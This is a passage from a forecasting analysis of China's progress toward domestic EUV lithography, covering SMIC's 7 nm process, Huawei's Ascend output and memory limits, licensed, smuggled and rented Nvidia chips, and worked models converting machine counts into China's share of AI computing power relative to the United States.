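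Published throughput and uptime figures are the next strongest evidence, especially if they come from the fab and cover months of operation. They can reveal weaknesses that a description of the machine leaves out. Kim Hyung-jun of Seoul National University told The Korea Herald that the new Chinese immersion machine is understood to have a single wafer stage, whereas ASML's have two and can measure one wafer while exposing another. A throughput figure would show how much the single stage slows production. Yield is just as useful. Shim expects the machine's early yields to be 10 to 20 percent and says mass production generally needs at least 70 percent, though a subsidised fab could accept less. Companies can choose which figures to publish, so published figures deserve less weight than a machine at work in a fab.

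Repeat orders rank third, because some Chinese fabs may buy domestic tools only to meet Beijing's quota. But the quota would not explain very large orders. AMEC says SMIC has bought at least 800 of its tools, which indicates real adoption. For EUV, the comparable sign would be a second, larger order from a fab that had run its first machines for at least a year.

Five-Year Plan targets show where officials intend to spend money, but they are weak evidence of how well the machines work. The outline of the 15th plan, which runs to 2030, is too vague to affect a forecast. It calls for better advanced manufacturing and faster development of key equipment, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026) is more specific, but the target apparently concerns self-sufficiency in chipmaking tools generally, which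 China could improve without EUV. A dated EUV target in a detailed plan would be more useful, particularly if officials later moved it. Even that would be limited evidence, since China had only one EUV prototype ten years after launching Made in China 2025.

Announcements by companies, universities and local governments come last. They are likely in every scenario, including the one in which China never succeeds.

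### A worked update

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to revise an estimate when a signal arrives. The forecaster first gives each scenario a probability, then estimates how likely the signal would be in each scenario. In this example, the signal is first working chips by the end of 2028, confirmed by someone outside the project who has examined them. All the inputs are invented, although the starting probabilities match the most optimistic adjustment above.

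| Scenario | Starting probability | Chance of confirmed chips by end of 2028 | Revised, if they appear | Revised, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (by end of 2031) | 15% | 90% | 29% | 3% |
| Middle (2032 to 2036) | 35% | 60% | 45% | 26% |
| Late (2037 or later, or never) | 50% | 25% | 27% | 71% |

For the early scenario, multiplying 15 percent by 90 percent gives 13.5 percent. The same calculation gives 21 percent for the middle scenario and 12.5 percent for the late one. These add up to 47 percent, the overall chance that the chips appear. Dividing each number by 47 percent gives the revised probabilities, which add up to 101 percent because of rounding. If the chips do not appear, the same calculation uses the chances of not seeing them, which are 10, 40 and 75 percent.

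Working chips would make the middle scenario the most likely, and the early scenario would still have less than a one in three chance. A missed deadline would be stronger evidence against the early scenario than working chips would be for it. The early scenario's probability would fall from 15 to 3 percent, because a country three years from volume production should be able to make a few working chips.

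Two people who agree on how to weigh the chips as evidence can still expect different dates if they start from different probabilities. With the unadjusted 5, 25 and 70 percent, the same chips would lead to 12, 41 and 47 percent, so the late scenario would remain the most likely.

Secrecy changes the estimate more if no chips appear than if they do. The Shenzhen team kept its prototype hidden for most of a year, and it might hide its first chips too. If that lowers the chances of seeing confirmed chips to 70, 45 and 20 percent under the three scenarios, seeing them would put the scenarios at 29, 43 and 28 percent, almost the same as before. But not seeing them would leave the early scenario at 7 percent instead of 3, because the chips might exist without anyone outside knowing.

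By the same arithmetic, announcements rank last because they are almost as likely in the late scenario as in the early one. Suppose the chance that some Chinese organisation announces an EUV breakthrough by 2028 is 95 percent in the early scenario, 90 percent in the middle one and 85 percent in the late one. An announcement would then change the probabilities of the three scenarios from 15, 35 and 50 percent to 16, 36 and 48. Ten announcements would not add up to ten such changes, since many would repeat the same claim or come from groups with the same reasons to exaggerate.

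## What AI chips China can get without EUV

The value of a Chinese EUV machine depends on how many AI chips China would have without it. Chinese companies already make AI chips with imported immersion lithography machines, buy some legally from abroad, smuggle in others and rent more in overseas data centres. Together these sources give them roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a processor that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, began shipping in 2022. A chip that does half as many operations per second counts as half an H100. The measure leaves out memory, networking and software, which also affect how much work a chip does.

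### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3, its third version of 7 nm. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with this process. It found that SMIC packs transistors about as densely as TSMC does in N6, a late version of TSMC's 7 nm process. SMIC appears to print guide lines 128 nm apart, which immersion DUV can do in one exposure, and then doubles the number of lines twice, leaving them 32 nm apart.

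The chip's finest wires are closer together than those in Intel's newest processors, at 32.5 nm compared with 36 nm. Ahmad and Wagner call this a cherry-picked measure, because achieving that density makes SMIC's process more complex and its chips less efficient. A low-power core in an Apple processor is 20 percent faster at integer calculations than the Huawei chip's best core, and draws 1 watt compared with the Huawei core's 4.5. Part of that difference comes from Apple's better designs.

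Multipatterning also slows production. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Huawei Ascend AI processor, according to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted in May 2026. TSMC takes about three months for similar nodes.

Estimates of SMIC's yield vary. People in the industry put it at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent, Hindustan Times reported in December 2026. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates 26 percent for SMIC's 7 nm chips and 90 percent for TSMC's, according to *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan). The two SMIC estimates may be for chips of different sizes. Huawei's main processor of 2026, the Ascend 950, contains two dies (pieces of silicon) of about 4 square centimetres each, while the dies in its predecessor, the 910C, are about 6.65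 square centimetres. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the simple yield model gives 45 percent for the smaller dies and 26 percent for the larger ones. Huawei probably shrank the dies to raise yield, according to *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Somala 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power.

SMIC may not get much further with this method. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. Epoch AI is slightly more optimistic and expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to fit 20 percent more transistors into the same area, or about 137 million per square millimetre. But the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips already fits about 224 million. SMIC could add more multipatterning, but Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense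 until at least 2030.

Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the number of DUV machines in Chinese fabs has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. The estimate probably covers only the more capable models, since ASML sells almost that many DUV machines worldwide in a single year. Only some of the machines in Chinese fabs make advanced chips. China also produces about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, so moving machines to AI processors would mean fewer chips for cars and consumer electronics. The few Chinese-made immersion machines in testing will not add much to the total soon.

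### Why memory limits Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, and they are much faster. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's is about 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power, though the figure could be as high as 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

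The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. SMIC could make more processors than Huawei has memory for. To make the dies for 1.5 million Ascends, SMIC would need about 5,300 wafers a month at a 40 percent yield, or 8,200 at a 26 percent yield. Its capacity for 7 nm and 5 nm chips was probably about 20,000 wafers a month before its current expansion, since SoylentNews describes the goal as a fivefold increase to 100,000. Phone chips and other companies' AI processors need some of that capacity. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, is also starting 7 nm production and could reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

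Huawei has had to find memory wherever it could, and Epoch AI estimates the following mix for 2026:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from a stockpile and smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

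Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. The chips with Chinese memory add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, just over 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Three-quarters of them are 950PRs, whose slower memory suits processing the user's prompt. Generating the answer needs faster memory because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly.

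Epoch AI cites forecasts that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even then, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. This projection may be too low because it leaves out chips that use other kinds of memory, though Huawei's published plans show no sign that it will rely on such chips after the 950PR. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. An optimistic calculation for 2030 gives Huawei 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028.

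Memory should matter less as CXMT grows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. More processors would do little for Huawei today, because it has no memory to pair with them. Better processors would do more. One way to make them is with finer transistors, so EUV would help with the growing gap in computing power per gigabyte.

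### Getting more from older nodes

Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips with each of the next two generations without waiting for a finer node, so the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be four times as fast as the 950. The N+4 node would fit only about a fifth more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies lower the yield, and when a large package fails, Huawei loses all the working dies and memory inside it. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

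Huawei also connects more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends into one fast network, compared with 72 processors in Nvidia's standard rack, and a new system due in the last quarter of 2026 links up to 8,192. The number of chips overstates Huawei's advantage, because every processor in Nvidia's rack can communicate with the others at full speed at the same time, while data for a distant chip in Huawei's largest system has to cross several shared connections, which may be congested. The design works best when Huawei's software can divide a model's work so that most communication stays between nearby chips. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's strongest area, but Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well they perform.

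Large clusters of weak chips use a lot of electricity, which China can usually supply. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is an example. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site had 170 megawatts of computing equipment and about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch AI measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, used that to estimate the site's power, and then estimated the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the site is one of China's largest AI data centres but has only 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

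Inefficient chips explain only part of this fourteenfold gap. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as Chinese chips. If Colossus 2 uses chips of that efficiency, it must have five to six times as much power as Horinger. China could build a site that large, but it would struggle to fill it with chips. Heffernan estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

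Better software could help Huawei get more performance from its Ascend chips. Huawei's CANN software is less mature than CUDA, its Nvidia counterpart. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve quickly as the chip shortage pushes Chinese developers onto Ascends and they report problems. This would narrow the gap with Nvidia in actual performance without changing the H100-equivalent figures.

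Huawei plans to rely on stacking processor dies after 2030, a method it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of 5 nm-class transistors take up the area of one, and signals can take short vertical paths instead of long horizontal ones. Huawei says the method raised transistor density by 54 percent and cut power use by 41 percent in a 2026 phone chip. By 2031, Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4 nm process. China can still import much of the equipment for bonding the layers, including the bonding machines, because export controls do not cover it.

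Stacking is much harder for AI chips than for phone chips. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work. If Huawei bonded whole wafers together, both layers would work in about half of the phone chips but only 1 or 2 percent of the AI chips. It could avoid most of that loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, or by using smaller dies. But an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip, and a second layer makes it harder to cool. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much denser dies.

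### Licensed and smuggled chips

The chips China could buy legally have depended on US export rules. Nvidia sold its A100 in China until October 2022, then sold versions with slower networking until the United States banned those a year later. Nvidia next sold the H20, which has about 15 percent of the computing power of the newer H200. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026). Those H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but their fast memory makes them more useful for running models than that figure suggests. All of China's legal purchases total about 460,000 H100-equivalents.

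Since January 2026, the United States has considered applications to sell China the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. Nvidia had licences and orders, but no H200s had reached China by May. SoylentNews reports that the United States required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad. If both governments allowed sales of 3 million H200s, China would gain more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article opposing the sales. That many H200s would also equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

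Smuggled chips may have added as much to China's computing power as legal purchases. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power at the time. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000, with a similarly wide range. These estimates can change a lot with new evidence. When news broke of a plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

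Trade records offer some independent evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing anything. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was using 36,000 advanced processors in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than they have from any other source. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a much wider range, 670,000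 to 9 million, but says the true number is probably near the low end. The high end is far above anything reporters have uncovered.

Distance seems to matter little when Chinese companies use these chips for large training runs. The chips exchange most of their data with each other inside the data centre, and the developer in China only has to send instructions and receive results. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but a reader disputed this. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

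A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A month earlier, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China's rented computing power would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It expected China's total from all sources to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, according to the Russian-language report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2027 total would be 7 million if the rule froze rentals at 1 million, or 6 million, almost a third below the forecast, if it ended them.

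The effect will depend on how many licences Washington grants and whether data-centre operators know who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. The Chinese AI company Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases would double to a year or more if it lost access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in November.

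### China's share of world AI compute

Estimates of China's share differ partly because some count chips on Chinese soil and others add the ones Chinese companies rent abroad. They also cover different dates:

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, clusters | May 2025 | Performance of large clusters in China | 15% |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | Chips in China and rented abroad | 14% (9 to 24%) |
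| Epoch AI, customs records | 2022 to mid-2026 | New computing power that went to China | About 10% |

The last two estimates are closer than they look. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the 20 million it uses as the world total. China's share also seems to be falling. The United States received about 72 percent of new AI computing power in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which uses the same Epoch AI data. China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they were slower on average. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11 percent of computing capacity measured by electric power, which makes inefficient chips count for more.

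ChinaTalk also estimated China's computing power from demand, by adding up what Chinese AI services and training runs need, and again reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This only weakly confirms the earlier figure, because it depends on an uncertain assumption about how many chips are in use. ChinaTalk calculated a minimum need of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that 20 percent of all the chips are working at any time. It considers anything from 10 to 30 percent possible, which would give a total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

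The Chinese government's figure for the country's AI computing power is lower than the latest American estimate. An official put it at 2,592 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent from a year earlier, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The official did not specify the precision of the calculations, and chips do less precise ones faster. At 16-bit precision, a common standard, the figure equals about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress counts about 3.6 million in China, after subtracting rented chips.

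Calculating China's share for December 2026 also requires a current world total. If ChinaTalk's figure of 20 million covers chips made through 2025, Nvidia's output this year raises the total to at least 43 million. The Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million for China would then be just under 11 percent of the total, or slightly less with other companies' chips included. Based on Epoch AI's customs data, China has about 10 percent, or about 12 percent with rented chips.

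A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is therefore that Chinese companies have access to about 11 percent of the world's AI computing power, including about 9 percent located in China. If the 11 percent figure has the same proportional uncertainty as ChinaTalk's total, the range is 7 to 19 percent.

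## Converting a date into AI computing power

AI Futures Project's list of questions that still need research includes how the EUV date would affect the gap in computing power between China and the United States. A rough estimate takes little more than multiplication, but some inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten. The calculation below is therefore best treated as a model to rerun with other assumptions, not as a forecast.

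### From machines to wafers

A wafer goes through an EUV machine once for every layer that the fab prints with EUV. The number of finished wafers is therefore:

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × hours × availability ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

A fab with ten Chinese EUV machines, each exposing 90 wafers an hour and available 60 percent of the time, would finish 25,920 wafers in a 720-hour month if each wafer needed 15 exposures (10 × 90 × 720 × 0.6 ÷ 15). If the machines exposed only 15 wafers an hour and were available 30 percent of the time, the fab would finish 2,160 wafers, one-twelfth as many.

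Fifteen exposures is about right for a 5 nm process. Van Gerven's *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* reports that TSMC used EUV for up to four layers in its first EUV process, a late version of 7 nm, and for up to 14 at 5 nm. The 3 nm process needs more than 20. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) puts the number for Samsung's 2 nm process in the high 20s. Each step to a finer node therefore cuts the number of wafers that a given fleet of machines can finish. A fab short of machines could instead use EUV for only the five hardest layers and print the rest with multipatterning, which would triple the number of wafers it could finish, with some loss of yield.

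The 90 wafers an hour and 60 percent in the good Chinese case are ambitious compared with what ASML's machines have done, though modest beside their specifications. Slides by Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*, show that customers had exposed 59 million wafers on EUV machines by the end of 2021 and 111 million a year later. The additional 52 million works out to 38 exposures an hour for each of the roughly 155 production machines ASML had shipped by mid-2022, counting every hour of the year. ASML's specifications for those machines ranged from 112 to 160. Some machines had only just arrived and were not yet running, and some customers may not have needed full output. The good Chinese case averages 54 exposures an hour (90 × 0.6), which only about a third of ASML's machines matched in 2022, and the poor case averages 4.5.

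A fab gets more output from the same number of machines as it gains experience. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's EUV fleet grew more than tenfold over six years, while the number of wafers it processed grew more than thirtyfold. Output per machine therefore roughly tripled, partly because the machines improved and partly because of work by TSMC's own engineers. A Chinese fab would start with low output per machine, close to where TSMC began.

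### How source power and dose set the speed

A brighter source or a lower dose shortens the exposure, but not the time a machine spends moving and measuring each wafer. Two figures for one ASML machine are enough to estimate both times. The NXE:3400C, which has a source of roughly 250 watts, exposes 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre and 135 an hour at 30. That is 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. The extra 10 millijoules cost 5.5 seconds, so at the lower dose the exposure takes 11 seconds and everything else takes about 10. In general:

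seconds per wafer ≈ 10.2 + 137 × dose ÷ source power

| Power at the intermediate focus | Wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² | Wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 W | 6 | 4 |
| 50 W | 55 | 39 |
| 100 W | 96 | 70 |
| 250 W | 170 | 135 |
| 500 W | 230 | 195 |

The formula slightly underestimates the output of ASML's current standard machine, which processes 220 wafers an hour at the higher dose with a source of more than 500 watts, because ASML also made the wafer stages faster. It greatly overestimates the output of early machines. For a 10-watt source and a dose of 10 millijoules, it gives 24 wafers an hour, but ASML's 2010 machine with those values managed at most ten, according to WikiChip. A newcomer's machines will therefore probably fall short of the table's figures.

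With mirrors as good as ASML's and a dose of 30 millijoules, the poor case needs about 18 watts at the focus and the good case about 140. If each mirror reflects 65 percent of the light instead of 70, those figures rise to about 40 and 310 watts. The source that Langdao exhibited in Shanghai would deliver roughly the 5 watts in the first row if the company measured its output at the plasma.

Lowering the dose can help make up for a weak source, but it reduces yield. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. When few photons land on a tiny feature, chance leaves some spots underexposed, and each of those may cause a broken wire or a missing contact.

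ASML will keep improving its machines too. It has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, so power should no longer limit them, and it projects an eventual 400 to 500 wafers an hour (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). By the table's formula, a stronger source alone would not raise output above 250 wafers an hour at the higher dose, so most of that gain has to come from handling the wafers faster.

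### From wafers to AI chips

The second half of the model converts wafers into computing power:

H100-equivalents = wafers × chips per wafer × yield × performance per chip

The H100 is a convenient unit because it is a chip of about 8 square centimetres made on a 5 nm-class process. A Chinese 5 nm chip with the same size and an equally good design would count as one H100. About 60 such chips fit on a wafer. If the fab with good machines has 0.15 defects per square centimetre and the fab with poor ones has 0.3, the simple yield model gives yields of 30 and 9 percent.

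Ten good machines would produce about 5.6 million H100-equivalents a year, six times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Ten poor ones would produce about 140,000, a sixth of that estimate. An analyst who knew only that a fab had ten Chinese EUV machines therefore couldn't tell whether China's output of AI chips was about to multiply or hardly change.

The good case would yield more than three-quarters as many wafers a month as TSMC was making for AI until recently. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12 percent of the world's 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for their 2025 production. That is around 33,000 wafers a month.

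But AI's use of wafers has since grown quickly. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC could be starting 180,000 3 nm wafers a month by early in the fourth quarter. AI takes just under 60 percent of that node's output this year, according to The Decoder, and SemiAnalysis expects 86 percent in 2027. That puts TSMC's AI wafers at 3 nm alone at about 100,000 a month. Ten good Chinese machines would support a quarter of that number, on an older node, while ten poor ones would support 2 percent.

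A separate calculation suggests that these estimates are about right. Kandek (2026), summarising an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, writes that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 for memory. Together, these wafers need about 2 million EUV exposures, or 3.5 machines working for a year. Each machine would average 65 exposures an hour, somewhat more than in the good case, as expected of newer ASML machines.

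### When something else runs out first

Patel's figures also imply that each wafer of processors needs nearly three wafers of memory. For China, HBM is likely to remain a tighter limit than processors when EUV production begins, at least if the machines are good. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese HBM could support about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 assumes Huawei's chips, which do little arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. If chips made with EUV did three times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, the same memory would support 3 million. Ten good machines could make enough processors for 5.6 million H100-equivalents, so almost half would have no memory. Ten poor machines would make far too few processors to use all the memory.

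Packaging, in which a factory joins processors and memory on one base, limited AI chip production outside China in 2025. The same four designers used more than 90 percent of both HBM and CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method. An extra EUV machine at TSMC would have added few AI chips that year. But packaging has been much quicker to expand than lithography. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and projects 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. At the 2025 ratio of packaging to processor wafers, China would need about 35,000 a month in the good case. TSMC grew from less than half that capacity to that level within a year. China would have to build most of the capacity itself.

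The last requirement is electricity. The world's first 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that ratio, a year's output from ten good machines would need about 4 gigawatts, perhaps twice that if Chinese chips are less efficient. China can probably supply that much power more easily than it can supply the chips.

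The rest of the fab is a fourth limit on a larger fleet. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, which is higher than other estimates. Existing lines could take ten good machines if they have the right etching and measuring tools, but a hundred would need new fabs.

### From the first machine to a fleet

ASML's early shipments show how slowly a toolmaker gets from a few machines to many. It shipped six of its 2010 model, then 15 of two later models between 2013 and 2016, none of them fit for volume production. The table starts in 2017, when ASML began shipping its first high-volume model. The figures combine WikiChip's counts with those of Maas and colleagues. The last column divides the number of wafers customers exposed each year by the average number of machines ASML had shipped by then.

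| Year | Machines shipped | Total since 2017 | Exposures per machine per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 10 | |
| 2018 | 18 | 28 | |
| 2019 | 26 | 54 | 17 |
| 2020 | 32 | 86 | 26 |
| 2021 | 42 | 128 | 35 |
| 2022 | 54 | 182 | 38 |

Total exposures grew almost ninefold between 2019 and 2022 because both the number of machines and the output of each machine increased. If China followed the same path, volume production would add little in its first year or two but a lot in its fifth.

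Shipments then stopped growing. In 2023 ASML planned to ship 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. It reported sales of 44 in 2025, plus four of its newest type. Weak orders probably explain much of the shortfall, since customers now want more machines than ASML can make. *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026) reports that the company aims for more than 60 in 2026 and about 80 in 2027. According to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026), the company had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028.

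A Chinese toolmaker would not have to wait for orders, but it would have to go from polishing a few mirrors in laboratories to polishing thousands in factories. Assuming its output would grow as ASML's did from 2017 is generous for the first years, because ASML had already built more than 20 EUV machines by then. The assumption may be too cautious for later years if Beijing pays for several assembly lines at once.

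### China's computing power relative to America's

The three scenarios can now be turned into shares. The calculation uses these assumptions:

- **United States.** It has three-quarters of the world's 43 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, or 32 million. Its stock doubles every year until the end of 2030 and then grows by either 30 or 50 percent a year.
- **China without EUV.** It has 8.8 million at the end of 2027, the Institute for Progress's forecast, including rented chips. This grows by 50 percent a year to 30 million at the end of 2030, and by 25 percent a year after that.
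- **Start of volume production.** 2031 in the early scenario, 2034 in the middle one and 2039 in the late one.
- **Fleet.** China adds machines at ASML's pace from 2017 to 2022, then 50 a year.
- **Output.** Each machine averages 20 exposures an hour, a little more than ASML's did in 2019. With 15 exposures per wafer, it finishes about 11,700 wafers a year.
- **Chips.** Each wafer gives 24 working chips (60 at a 40 percent yield). Each chip equals two H100s until the end of 2035, about as much as one die in Nvidia's 2026 chips, and four from 2036.
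- **Everything else keeps up.** All EUV wafers go to AI, no chips wear out, and memory, packaging and electricity are sufficient.

The table gives China's stock at the end of each year as a percentage of America's, for both rates of US growth after 2030.

| Volume production | 2030 | 2035, US +30% | 2035, US +50% | 2040, US +30% | 2040, US +50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (2031) | 6% | 12% | 6% | 26% | 6% |
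| Middle (2034) | 6% | 6% | 3% | 13% | 3% |
| Late (2039) | 6% | 5% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Never | 6% | 5% | 2% | 4% | 1% |

China's stock today is about 14 percent of America's on the same measure, so the ratio falls until 2030 in every row. Chinese EUV machines can't prevent that decline, because even the early date is after 2030. In 2035 the middle scenario is almost the same as the "never" scenario, and a 2039 start has almost no effect by 2040. Volume production therefore takes roughly five years to affect the balance of computing power.

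US growth matters about as much as the date China builds its own EUV machines. With an early start, China would reach a quarter of the American stock of AI computing power by 2040 under slower US growth, but the same machines and chips would only keep it at 6 percent under faster growth. The faster-growth column probably understates China's share somewhat, because part of America's growth would come from better chip designs, which Chinese engineers could learn from.

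Precise growth rates are hard to justify. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If America's stock grew 2.5-fold a year until 2030, China's share that year would be 2 percent instead of 6. Such growth cannot last until 2040. Even if America's stock only doubled each year and energy efficiency kept improving by 34 percent a year, the rate measured in the same paper, American AI would use more than ten times as much electricity in 2040 as the whole country does now.

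Experts also disagree about which limit will slow the United States first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that it will probably be power. Patel doesn't expect power to be a problem there, and expects ASML's output to be the main constraint on AI by 2030. If Patel is right, lithography machines will limit both countries in the 2030s, and each Chinese machine will matter more. American computing power could still grow through better chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and speed took more than three years to double. The table's H100-equivalents ignore memory, so they may exaggerate what either side gains from faster chips.

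The starting point is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts only legally purchased chips, finds that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's computing power and five American companies owned more than 70 percent. Starting from that ratio would halve the 2030 figure to about 3 percent.

Machine quality can matter more than several years of delay. If China started early and doubled the output of its EUV fleet, by building twice as many machines or by matching the productivity of ASML's in 2022, it would have 49 percent of America's stock of AI computing power in 2040 with slower US growth, and 12 percent with faster growth. If it started early but its machines stayed as bad as those in the poor case, with 4.5 exposures an hour and a 9 percent yield, it would have only 5 percent with slower US growth, which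 is less than it would have if it started with good machines in 2034.

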